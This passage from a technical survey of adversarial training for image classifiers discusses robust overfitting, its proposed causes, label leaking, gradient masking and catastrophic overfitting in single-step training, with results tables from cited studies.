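| ImageNet | 37.3% → 14.5% | 25.7% → 35.0% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, boundary error, the share of images the network classifies correctly only when they are unaltered, grows by 8.7 points. Of these, 8.2 points come from the share it classified correctly both with and without the attack, and 0.5 from the share it got wrong in both cases. Clean accuracy therefore rises by 0.5 points while adversarial accuracy falls by 8.2, and the growth in boundary error accounts for the whole fall.

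The sum of the two accuracies drops by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10. The share of images in "right on both" falls by 8.2 points, and a 0.5-point fall in "wrong on both" offsets part of that loss. On CIFAR-100, the sum drops by 5.3 points, with a 6.7-point fall in "right on both" partly offset by a 1.4-point fall in "wrong on both".

On ImageNet, by contrast, "right on both" falls by 22.8 points and "wrong on both" rises by 13.5 points, as the network stops recognising some images even when they are clean. Together, these changes lower the sum of the two accuracies by 36.3 points.

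All of these are net changes, and more images than that change places. Lee and Chung compared the best and last checkpoints of PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks image by image, over ten training runs on CIFAR-10:

| Result under PGD-20 | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Right at both checkpoints | 34.4% |
| Right at the best checkpoint, wrong at the last | 10.2% |
| Wrong at the best checkpoint, right at the last | 3.3% |
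| Wrong at both checkpoints | 52.1% |

The networks stopped correctly classifying 10.2 percent of the test images under attack, nearly a quarter of those they had classified correctly at the peak, and started correctly classifying another 3.3 percent. Adversarial accuracy therefore fell by 6.9 points, from 44.6 to 37.7 percent. Some images would probably switch in each direction between any two checkpoints, so not all of the 10.2 percent should be attributed to robust overfitting.

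Lee and Chung also tested the last checkpoint on clean versions of the lost images, and it classified more than 95 percent of them correctly. This is direct evidence that the lost images move almost entirely into "right only when clean", which the joint table above could only suggest. As the budget grew from zero to 8/255, accuracy on these images dropped steeply towards zero. With TRADES the pattern was the same but milder, with 7.3 percent of images lost and 3.7 percent won.

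### The learning-rate schedule

Adversarial accuracy peaks so soon after the learning-rate drop that the drop may seem to cause the later decline. Rice and colleagues tried four other schedules on a PreActResNet-18: many small drops spread over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine-shaped decrease, and a cycle in which the learning rate first rises and then falls. The smoother schedules gave smoother curves and lower peaks, but adversarial accuracy still fell late in training under nearly all of them. Only the cyclic schedule produced its best checkpoint near the end of the run.

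The height of the peak depends on how far the learning rate drops. With a starting value of 0.1 and a single drop at epoch 100, the same network reached these peaks:

| Learning rate after the drop | Highest adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.7% |
| 0.03 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 53.3% |
| 0.008 | 53.9% |
| 0.006 | 54.0% |

Halving the learning rate gave a peak more than two and a half points lower than dividing it by ten. The last three rows are within a point of each other, which is too close to rank them. The timing of the learning rate drop mattered even less, with peaks between 52.6 and 53.1 percent when it came at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90. All of these runs still showed the late fall in accuracy.

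Adversarial accuracy can also start to fall without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training began at the lower learning rate of 0.01, it began to decline before the first scheduled drop, and after only nine epochs with the $\ell_2$ budget. Rice and colleagues take this to mean that the decline starts once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. If so, the threshold differs between datasets, because their ImageNet network with the $\ell_2$ budget showed no significant change at 0.01 and got worse only after the rate was cut to 0.001.

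A schedule can end the run before adversarial accuracy begins to fall. Rice and colleagues trained with single-step attacks for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule and finished at 46.8 percent adversarial accuracy, about the same as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. With more epochs the fall returned, and with too few the network hadn't learned enough. The TRADES schedule, which has 100 epochs and learning-rate drops at 75 and 90, showed no fall on the small PreActResNet-18 but did on the larger Wide ResNet. A curve without a late fall may therefore come from a short run, which is in effect a form of early stopping.

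### Budget and model size

Adversarial training with a budget of zero is ordinary training, in which accuracy seldom falls late. One would expect the late fall to grow with the budget, and it does in the curves of Wei and colleagues for budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The fall is fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger budgets. Wei and colleagues claim this trend only for budgets up to 8/255.

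The $\ell_2$ results of Rice and colleagues loosely fit the same pattern. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8 levels produces a change with a straight-line length of about 443/255, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255. In that sense the $\ell_2$ budget is smaller than the 8-level budget, and its falls are smaller on SVHN (1.2 points against 6.6), CIFAR-10 (2.7 against 8.2) and CIFAR-100 (5.7 against 6.7). The CIFAR-10 networks also differed, with a PreActResNet-18 for the $\ell_2$ budget and the Wide ResNet for the 8-level budget, so the budgets may not explain all of that gap.

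Larger networks do better throughout, but they don't escape the fall. Rice and colleagues varied the width of the 28-layer Wide ResNet, where the width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer:

| Width factor | Adversarial accuracy, best | Adversarial accuracy, end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 points |

Beyond a width factor of 5, extra width kept improving adversarial accuracy at the end of training, while extra epochs reduced it at every width. This difference is slightly surprising, because a wider network has more capacity to memorise its training images and longer training lets a network fit them more closely, so both might be expected to do the same harm. The widest network still had lower adversarial accuracy at the end of training (51.2 percent) than the narrower one at its peak (56.8 percent), so for these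 two networks the choice of checkpoint mattered more than doubling the width.

### Do recent training recipes still show the late fall?

*ExGrad* (2026), which proposes removing part of the clean-image gradient from each update, reports that accuracy under PGD-20 declines markedly after epoch 100 in its baseline, plain PGD training. The decline is much smaller with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. Lee and Chung also find a late decline in plain PGD training.

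Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, affects adversarial accuracy more early in training than late. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the recent optimiser Muon with the older SGD and AdamW on a PreActResNet-18, measuring the share of images still classified correctly under attacks in several norms. By epochs 10 to 15, this share had reached about 40 to 44 percent with Muon, 25 to 35 percent with SGD and 30 to 38 percent with AdamW. Between epochs 40 and 100, Muon and SGD both settled at about 40 percent. The paper concludes that Muon by itself does not eliminate robust overfitting.

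Learning from a teacher can nearly remove the late fall in adversarial accuracy or leave it in full, depending on the teacher. In Lee and Chung's experiments, adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak to the end of training with one teacher, but by only 0.5 points with another. Final clean accuracy was almost the same, at 84.3 and 85.1 percent respectively. The first teacher was more robust, with 66.1 percent accuracy under AutoAttack against 57.7 percent for the second, so a more robust teacher does not guarantee a smaller fall. Lee and Chung's explanation for the late fall involves training images that the student network is too small to learn robustly.

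Extra training data makes the curves harder to read. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 previously unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled, and drew half of each batch from them. The smoothed adversarial accuracy curve was roughly flat, even though accuracy peaked at 59.8 percent and averaged 52.9 percent at the end, a gap of 6.9 points. Adversarial accuracy varied within a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch, and the best checkpoint's score was largely due to chance. Clean accuracy also varied, from 82.8 percent at the best checkpoint to an average of 77.0 percent at the end. A gap between best and final accuracy is therefore not enough to diagnose robust overfitting, because noise around a flat curve can produce a gap of the same size.

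More recent recipes replace such collections with synthetic images from diffusion models, a kind of image generator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines synthetic images with features taken from the generator and finds consistent gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Such gains don't show how accuracy changes over the epochs, since a network can end training with higher accuracy than earlier networks and still have fallen from its own peak.

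The same gap in the evidence exists for the largest models, because the 2025 and 2026 curves described here come mostly from networks about the size of ResNet-18. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Lee and Chung list is a far bigger Wide ResNet from 2024, with 93.68 percent clean accuracy and 73.71 percent under AutoAttack. Those figures come from one released checkpoint, so they don't show whether adversarial accuracy was still rising or had begun to fall when its developers saved it.

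## Why does adversarial accuracy fall late in training while clean accuracy holds?

Late in adversarial training, a network gets better at classifying perturbed training images and worse at classifying perturbed test images, while its accuracy on clean test images barely changes. Ordinary overfitting can't fully explain this, because the clean test images are new to the network too.

In Lee and Chung's image-by-image comparison, the last checkpoint still recognised the clean versions of nearly all the test images that had lost their robustness, about as high a share as among the images that stayed robust. This is partly a selection effect, since an image that once withstood an attack is probably an easy one. Still, the network can recognise these images when they are clean, but a smaller change than before is now enough to fool it.

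An explanation therefore has to identify something that lowers the loss on perturbed training images and makes the model misclassify more perturbed test images, without reducing its accuracy on clean test images.

### Memorising the perturbed training images

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, begin by constructing a classifier with exactly this profile. Take an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that is accurate on clean images but easy to fool, and training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Then define

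$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This classifier gets every perturbed training image right, because an attack can't move an image further than $\varepsilon$. It gets nearly all clean test images right because $f_{\text{clean}}$ does. But a perturbed test image usually lies far from every training image, so $f_{\text{clean}}$ decides, and the attack can fool it. (The construction requires images of different classes to be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so that no two regions with different labels overlap.)

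Such a classifier also needs relatively few weights. For $N$ training images with $D$ values each, Li and Li prove that memorisation adds roughly $ND$ weights to a network that is already accurate on clean images. By contrast, for some data distributions, the number of weights needed for robustness on new images grows exponentially with $D$. This second result is a worst case and may not apply to photographs.

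The existence of a cheap solution doesn't mean that training finds it, so Li and Li also analysed training on a simple kind of artificial data. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed pattern multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ and by the label, which is +1 or −1. The other patches contain random noise unrelated to the label. In a photograph of a cat, the signal might be the whiskers and the noise the background. During training, the attack can weaken the signal but can't touch the noise, and its budget is just below $\alpha$, so it can remove nearly all of the signal. A two-layer network then learns in three phases:

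1. Its response to the signal grows quickly, until it classifies clean inputs correctly.
2. That growth stalls. The clean inputs have little loss left, and the perturbed ones contain hardly any signal to learn from.
3. The network lowers the remaining loss by responding to the particular noise in each training input, until it classifies the perturbed versions correctly too.

The network raises its responses to a power $q$, which makes a weakened signal nearly useless. If the attack leaves 1 percent of the signal and $q$ is 3, the signal contributes a millionth of what it did. The network can make up for this loss on training inputs, because it has memorised their noise, but not on new inputs, whose noise is different. Li and Li prove that training ends with clean test error and robust training error both close to zero, but robust test error of at least about one half, which is no better than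 guessing between two classes.

They also simulated this with 20 training inputs. The network classified all of them correctly, both clean and attacked, but its accuracy on test inputs was 98.5 percent when they were clean and 17.5 percent when they were attacked. Memorisation explains only part of that low score. They list the same value, 10, for the signal strength and the attack budget, so an attack can erase the signal completely, and no classifier could then get more than half of the attacked test inputs right. The theorem covers only the end of training and doesn't show that adversarial accuracy on test data was ever higher, so it explains the gap between training and test data better than the late fall.

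Real networks can memorise perturbed images. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which leave no general pattern to learn. The network reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the training images, both clean and attacked. Plain PGD training failed on the same labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable, but it succeeded when the loss shifted gradually from clean to perturbed images. Wider networks also fit perturbed images better. In Li and Li's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial accuracy on training images was 64.2 percent for the narrowest Wide ResNet and 99.6 percent for one ten times as wide.

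### Low-quality images and overconfident labels

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, found that it matters a great deal which images are removed from the training set, which implies that memorising some images does more harm than memorising others. They scored each training image by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack, and called the images with the lowest scores low-quality. Then they trained new networks on smaller sets, removing images either at random or in order of score, starting with the lowest.

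On CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training, the late fall disappeared once they had removed about the worst 30 percent of images. With TRADES it took about 50 percent. Random removal generally left a clear fall, whatever the size of the remaining set. (The higher figure for TRADES is puzzling, since Dong, Liu and Shang also argue that TRADES fits low-quality images less closely to begin with.)

Wrong labels are probably only a minor cause of the late fall in adversarial accuracy. Dong, Liu and Shang inspected the lowest-quality images, found that many were ambiguous, and concluded that low quality was not simply due to mislabelling. They also cite research that found few wrong labels in standard datasets.

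Dong, Xu and colleagues suggest that a label can be right for an image but a bad target for its perturbed version. Standard "one-hot" labels assign all the probability to one class. Some images lie close to the decision boundary, and full confidence in one class is no longer reasonable once an attack has altered them. The network can then fit the label only by memorising the image. As evidence, they report that the late fall doesn't occur at small perturbation budgets, where the perturbed image stays close to the original, although Wei and colleagues did see a mild fall at 2/255. Dong, Xu and colleagues also trained two networks from different random starts and found that the networks largely agreed on which training images were hardest under attack (rank correlation 0.85).

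Less confident targets should then reduce the fall. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of handling the labels, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PGD-10:

| Training | Adversarial, best | Adversarial, end | Clean, best | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 52.64% | 44.92% | 83.75% | 84.82% |
| With label smoothing | 53.70% | 48.90% | 82.68% | 85.16% |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.79% | 54.83% | 82.35% | 82.79% |
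| With co-teaching | 51.27% | 50.52% | 81.94% | 82.22% |

Label smoothing moves the same small amount of confidence from the correct class to the others for every image. It reduced the fall in adversarial accuracy from 7.7 to 4.8 points. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalises departures from it, so an image that the network predicted with low confidence keeps a soft target. Co-teaching trains two networks, each on images that the other has selected. These two methods each cut the fall to a point or less, which suggests that how a method treats particular images matters more than the average confidence of the labels.

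They also ended with clean accuracy two to three points below plain PGD training. Dong, Liu and Shang likewise found that removing low-quality images lowers clean accuracy, because ordinary training benefits from hard images. This may be one reason clean accuracy rises slowly late in training, because fitting the hard images could raise accuracy on clean test images even as it lowers accuracy under attack.

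### Fitting noise in images the network can't learn

Lee and Chung argue that whether an image is too hard depends on the network. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random starts each, and took each network at its peak. They call a training image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under PGD-10. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for MobileNet-V2 (a small network), 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet. Since larger networks can learn many of the images that smaller ones can't, bad labels can't be the main problem.

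Their theory uses patches like those of Li and Li, with two changes. The attack can no longer remove nearly all of the signal, and a few training inputs carry a different signal that the network cannot represent. Without such inputs, the loss shrinks once the network has learned the ordinary signal, so training does not drive it to memorise noise, and robust test error goes to zero. With even a few, their loss stays high, and the network can lower it only by memorising their noise. Robust test error then ends at one half or more, even when every test input carries the ordinary signal.

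In this theory, memorisation makes the network vulnerable on new images because an attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to an image and set off a response that overpowers the signal. The noise in a clean test image rarely resembles that pattern, so the response stays weak and the network still classifies the image correctly.

If the network learns nothing general from the unlearnable images, their labels shouldn't matter. Lee and Chung tested this by shuffling the labels of ResNet-18's unlearnable images and training with PGD. The network still reached nearly 100 percent adversarial accuracy on those training images. Its adversarial accuracy on test images followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels, including the late fall. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did far more damage. When they replaced up to 20 percent of a set of learnable images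 with unlearnable ones, the fall grew with the share replaced.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that noise-fitting is a cause, because they change only the suspected images in the training. The theory has the same weakness as Li and Li's. Its training attacks change only the signal patch, while PGD can change every pixel.

### Losing features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose an explanation based on the features that the network uses. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel is evidence for either class and against the other eight in CIFAR-10. Early in training, relying on wheels lowers the loss because it rules out most wrong answers. Later, when the loss is already low, relying on wheels keeps it from falling further. With a one-hot label for a car, the loss is smallest when the truck score is as low as possible, and wheels raise that score. The network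 can lower its loss by relying on features that only cars have, but this leaves it with less evidence when an attack obscures those features.

To measure the effect, they multiplied each feature in the network's last layer by its weight in the score for a class, then averaged the results over attacked test images of that class. This gives a profile of the features the network uses to recognise the class. They then added up the similarity between the profiles of every pair of classes, counting only positive values. For ten classes, the total ranges from 0 to 90.

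| Checkpoint (CIFAR-10, budget 8/255) | Similarity score | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The score rises and falls with adversarial accuracy. When the network learned from a teacher's softer labels instead, the scores at the best and last checkpoints did not differ much. Wei and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier with three classes. They proved that above a certain budget, minimising the loss drives the weight on shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would make correct answers under attack more likely. Softer labels raise that threshold.

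The analysis doesn't explain why adversarial accuracy on training images keeps rising in real runs. It deals with the average loss over all possible data, so dropping the shared features would lower adversarial accuracy on training images as well as test images. Wei and colleagues say that the network also memorises training images, so their account adds to the memorisation explanation and doesn't replace it. The similarity scores are also only correlational evidence, since a network that is losing robustness for some other reason might stop using shared features as a result.

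Their explanation is at least compatible with steady clean accuracy. They found much lower similarity scores in ordinarily trained networks, which classify clean images very well, so a network apparently doesn't need most shared features to classify clean images.

### Which experiments separate the explanations?

In all of these explanations, the network first learns useful general features, then reduces its remaining training loss in a way that doesn't help on new perturbed images. The explanations disagree about which training images drive the second stage. In Li and Li's theorem, the network memorises the noise in every training input, so removing the hardest inputs shouldn't prevent the fall. In Lee and Chung's, only the unlearnable inputs cause the fall. The removal experiments favour Lee and Chung, probably because Li and Li assume an attack strong enough to remove nearly all the signal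 from every input, while many CIFAR-10 images remain recognisable to a network at the usual attack budget.

The effect of removing hard images is also difficult to reconcile with the shared-feature explanation. One-hot labels discourage shared features in easy images too, so a network trained only on easy images should still lose those features, and its adversarial accuracy should still fall. However, the hard images may mostly be those that resemble another class, in which case removing them would relieve much of the pressure to lose shared features. Measuring the similarity score in networks trained without the hard images would test this.

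Lee and Chung's comparison of two teachers supports the same conclusion as removal. Both teachers supplied soft labels, but only one nearly eliminated the fall. The difference was how confident the teachers were about the unlearnable images, which Lee and Chung measured by entropy. For ten classes, entropy runs from 0 (complete certainty) to about 2.3 (all classes equally likely). It averaged 0.059 for the teacher whose networks had the large fall and 1.882 for the other. Networks that learned from the less confident teacher ended with about 83 percent adversarial accuracy on training images, against 96 percent with the confident one, so they left more of the training set unfitted. Soft labels evidently don't prevent the fall if they are still confident about the unlearnable images.

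Training with budgets above 8/255 could also distinguish between the explanations. If larger budgets make one-hot labels unsuitable for more images, the fall should keep growing. Wei and colleagues expect it to shrink, because a network trained with a very large budget learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. The falls they measured did shrink, from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255, but peak adversarial accuracy was also lower at larger budgets, at 47.8, 38.7 and 31.3 percent respectively. As a share of the peak, the falls were 11, 12 and 10 percent, so this experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

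Network size is a problem for Lee and Chung's explanation. They found 5,217 unlearnable images for ResNet-18 and only 1,697 for a 28-layer Wide ResNet, so adversarial accuracy should fall less for the Wide ResNet. Yet it fell by 6.9 points in their ResNet-18 runs and by 8.2 in the Wide ResNet that Rice and colleagues trained. The two experiments used different settings, and a larger network may memorise its fewer unlearnable images more thoroughly, but the number of such images doesn't determine the size of the fall on its own.

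The theories also explain little about the timing of the fall. It usually begins soon after the learning rate drops, and Dong, Xu and colleagues place the memorisation of hard images at about that point. But Lee and Chung analyse training with a fixed learning rate, as do Li and Li, and Wei and colleagues analyse only the weights that minimise the loss, so none of their theorems explains why a lower rate would trigger the fall. The theorems also don't explain the ImageNet runs of Rice and colleagues, in which clean accuracy fell along with adversarial accuracy.

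## When is a high adversarial accuracy misleading?

Adversarial accuracy is especially likely to overstate robustness when researchers train and test a network with the same single-step attack. Training rewards any change that makes this attack fail, whether or not it makes the network more robust. In extreme cases, adversarial accuracy exceeds clean accuracy.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that an ImageNet network trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images better than clean ones. They compared it with a network trained and tested on another single-step attack, which moves each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability and doesn't use the true label. Budgets are in levels out of 255:

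| Attack in training and testing | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At a budget of 8, FGSM accuracy is 12.1 points above clean accuracy. At least 12.1 percent of the test images, or 6,050 of 50,000, must therefore be in the joint table's category for images that the model classifies correctly only when they are attacked.

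The changes that FGSM makes to an image depend on the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues believe that the resulting pattern is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn to infer the label from it. This doesn't help the network classify clean images, which don't contain the pattern, or images from attacks that leave a different one.

Kurakin and colleagues say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made using the true label but misclassifies a version made without it. By this definition, labels can leak even when adversarial accuracy stays below clean accuracy. They went back to the network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found up to 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images. FGSM caused far more errors than that, so nobody had noticed the leak.

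The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label, and also when the attack was iterative. Kurakin and colleagues presume that iterative attacks avoid it because their many steps produce more varied and less predictable changes. They recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction, or using another single-step attack that doesn't need the label.

Using predicted labels to make the training images has a surprisingly large effect on accuracy under FGSM. In an earlier comparison at budget 16, a network trained on ordinary FGSM images had 83.2 percent accuracy under FGSM. A network trained on FGSM images made with predicted labels had only 40.0 percent, close to the 36.7 percent of a network without adversarial training. The two training attacks are identical on images the network classifies correctly, so the difference must start with the images it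 misclassifies.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) argues that label leaking can occur even when the attack doesn't use the true label. In its experiment, a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with the least-likely-class attack had an accuracy of 92.3 percent on clean images and 95.2 percent under FGSM at budget 16. The result supports the claim only for the attack used in training, because the FGSM test attack does use the true label. Under the least-likely-class attack, accuracy was just over 90 percent, below clean accuracy.

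Their explanation doesn't require the network to read a label from the image. In smaller networks, they found that after a short FGSM step, the gradient pointed slightly against the gradient at the clean image. Moving further in the original direction would then lower the loss and could correct mistakes. An iterative attack can avoid this problem because it recomputes the gradient after every small step. An iterative attack with a budget of only 4 reduced the 110-layer network's accuracy to 9.2 percent.

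### One step against many

Avoiding the true label doesn't make a single-step attack reliable. Kurakin and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks with the least-likely-class attack and tested them with both the single-step attack and an iterative version of it:

| Training | Test attack | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Single-step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
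| Adversarial | Iterative | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary | Single-step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary | Iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At budget 16, the adversarially trained network's clean and adversarial accuracies sum to 151.5 percent under the single-step attack and 78.9 percent under the iterative one. Of the 72.6-point difference, 0.2 points come from clean accuracy and 72.4 from replacing one large step with 20 steps of one level each. The apparent benefit of adversarial training shrinks from 44.4 points to 0.8 under the iterative attack.

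In the single-step results, adversarial accuracy rises from 73.5 percent at budget 2 to 74.5 percent at budget 8. This is a warning sign because robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. Every change allowed at budget 2 is also allowed at budget 8, so the attack at budget 8 must have missed harmful changes that the attack at budget 2 found.

Iterative attacks differ in strength too. At budget 16, Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 23.2 percent accuracy under an iterative attack that raises the loss on the true label, and 1.5 percent under the iterative least-likely-class attack.

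This kind of failure is usually called gradient masking. Harmful changes exist within the budget, but the network's gradient doesn't lead the attack to them. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes one way this can happen. If a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the loss around an image is almost flat, so an attack with few steps stalls while a longer one still reaches the decision boundary. Na and colleagues don't count their networks as examples of gradient masking, because the gradient is still available and only changes direction quickly. In both cases, an attack that takes a single step from the clean image is a poor test of robustness.

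### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on single-step attacks can be fairly robust for many epochs and then lose nearly all of its robustness within one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They were interested in FGSM training because it costs only about twice as much per epoch as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they tested several versions against PGD-50 with ten random restarts:

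| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two collapsed versions have higher clean accuracy than PGD-7, so clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. FGSM accuracy is even more misleading. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 test images during FGSM training. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1 to 0.0 percent while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5 percent higher than under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been nearly as effective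 as the longer one.

Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44 to 11 percent between two consecutive checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. The rise makes sense if the training attack has stopped working, because the network is then effectively training on clean images.

Even at this speed, images lose their robustness at different times. Of the initially robust images, 16 percent lost it at least 100 batches before the median image. The first to do so tended to be images whose correct class had only a small lead over the others. In a second training run, images lost their robustness in a similar order, though the rank correlation was only 0.48.

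### Why the single step stops working

Wong and colleagues first suspected that the training images lacked variety. FGSM from a clean image changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so the network might become robust only to changes of that size. As support, they found that PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to use changes smaller than the full budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD-10 but enlarging every change to the full budget. The network reached 50.64 percent adversarial accuracy, compared with 50.48 percent for normal PGD-10 training, so variety in the size of the changes was not essential.

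They proposed instead that the loss stops being locally linear, so that FGSM no longer finds the worst allowed change. To measure linearity within the budget, they compared the gradient at an image $x$ with the gradient after a random change $\eta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The result is 1 if the loss is linear within the perturbation budget and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. This value dropped sharply at the collapse.

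A random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got almost the same benefit without randomness by reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping, adversarial accuracy was 45.35 percent with the smaller step and 45.60 percent with a random start, compared with 36.35 percent for plain FGSM. A random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 adversarial accuracy was zero.

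A drop in linearity at the moment of collapse could be a side effect, so experiments that change linearity directly are better evidence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for misaligned gradients, and FGSM training no longer collapsed, even at larger budgets. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) prevented the collapse by adding noise to the images, and attributes this to better local linearity, not to extra variety in the data. Loss of local linearity is now the usual explanation, but it doesn't explain why the model loses linearity during training.

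Later research has looked for signs that appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the single-step attack already lowers the loss on a few training images by then, and that penalising these cases prevented the collapse. Pan found that the training attack and a PGD attack began to point in different directions 200 to 300 batches beforehand, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.79 to 0.32.

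Pan also offers a reason why training doesn't repair the damage. A running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse, so he measured accuracy and loss along a straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. PGD-10 accuracy fell by about three quarters, while the training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its usual level. Minimizing the loss therefore did little to move the weights back toward the robust ones. The measurements come from one architecture on CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for other architectures or datasets.

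### Detecting the collapse

Wong and colleagues propose running PGD-5 on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, which takes little compute. If accuracy against the attack suddenly drops, they propose stopping training and going back to an earlier checkpoint. Training images are enough for this check because the collapse affects them too.

The same check would miss robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy on training images keeps rising. The two problems differ in several ways:

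| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within an epoch or a few | Over many epochs |
| Multi-step accuracy, test images | Falls to about zero | Usually falls by several points |
| Multi-step accuracy, training images | Falls to about zero | Keeps rising |
| Accuracy under the training attack, test images | Jumps | Falls |

Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting may have something in common. Wei and colleagues found that their measure of features shared between classes fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, compared with 9.0 at the end of a run with robust overfitting, though this is only a correlation.

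A multi-step attack can also be too weak to reveal a loss of robustness. During the collapse that Pan studied, PGD-3 accuracy rose to 86 percent while PGD-10 accuracy plummeted. PGD-3 took three steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel value at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the budget of 8/255. PGD-10 accuracy can be misleading too. In one of Pan's runs, it stayed high on the images set aside for monitoring even though the network had lost its robustness on the test set.

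Catastrophic overfitting remains a central obstacle to fast adversarial training, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compared more than twenty methods under the same training conditions. One method, ELLE, tries to prevent it by keeping the loss locally linear. Over three CIFAR-10 runs, ELLE averaged 47.19 percent accuracy under PGD-50 (standard deviation 8.82 points) but only 32.46 percent under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27 points). Those figures would fit two sound networks and a third with about 37 percent accuracy under PGD-50 and 3 percent under AutoAttack.

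The collapse can be prevented, even without random noise. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a noise-free single-step method that avoided it in every configuration tested at 8/255. In the comparison by Pan and Yao, the two best single-step methods on CIFAR-10, NuAT and LIET, reached 50.10 and 49.99 percent under AutoAttack, close to the 50.49 percent of PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, LIET was again close to PGD training, at 26.64 percent against 26.90, but NuAT reached only 14.41 percent.

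## Must adversarial training cost clean accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually classify clean images less accurately than ordinary networks. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) reports a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 95.2 percent after ordinary training and 87.3 percent after adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is inevitable. Some have proved that it is for particular kinds of data. Others doubt that those proofs apply to photographs, and attribute the loss to small datasets, simple models or the definition of robustness.

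### One reliable feature and many weak ones

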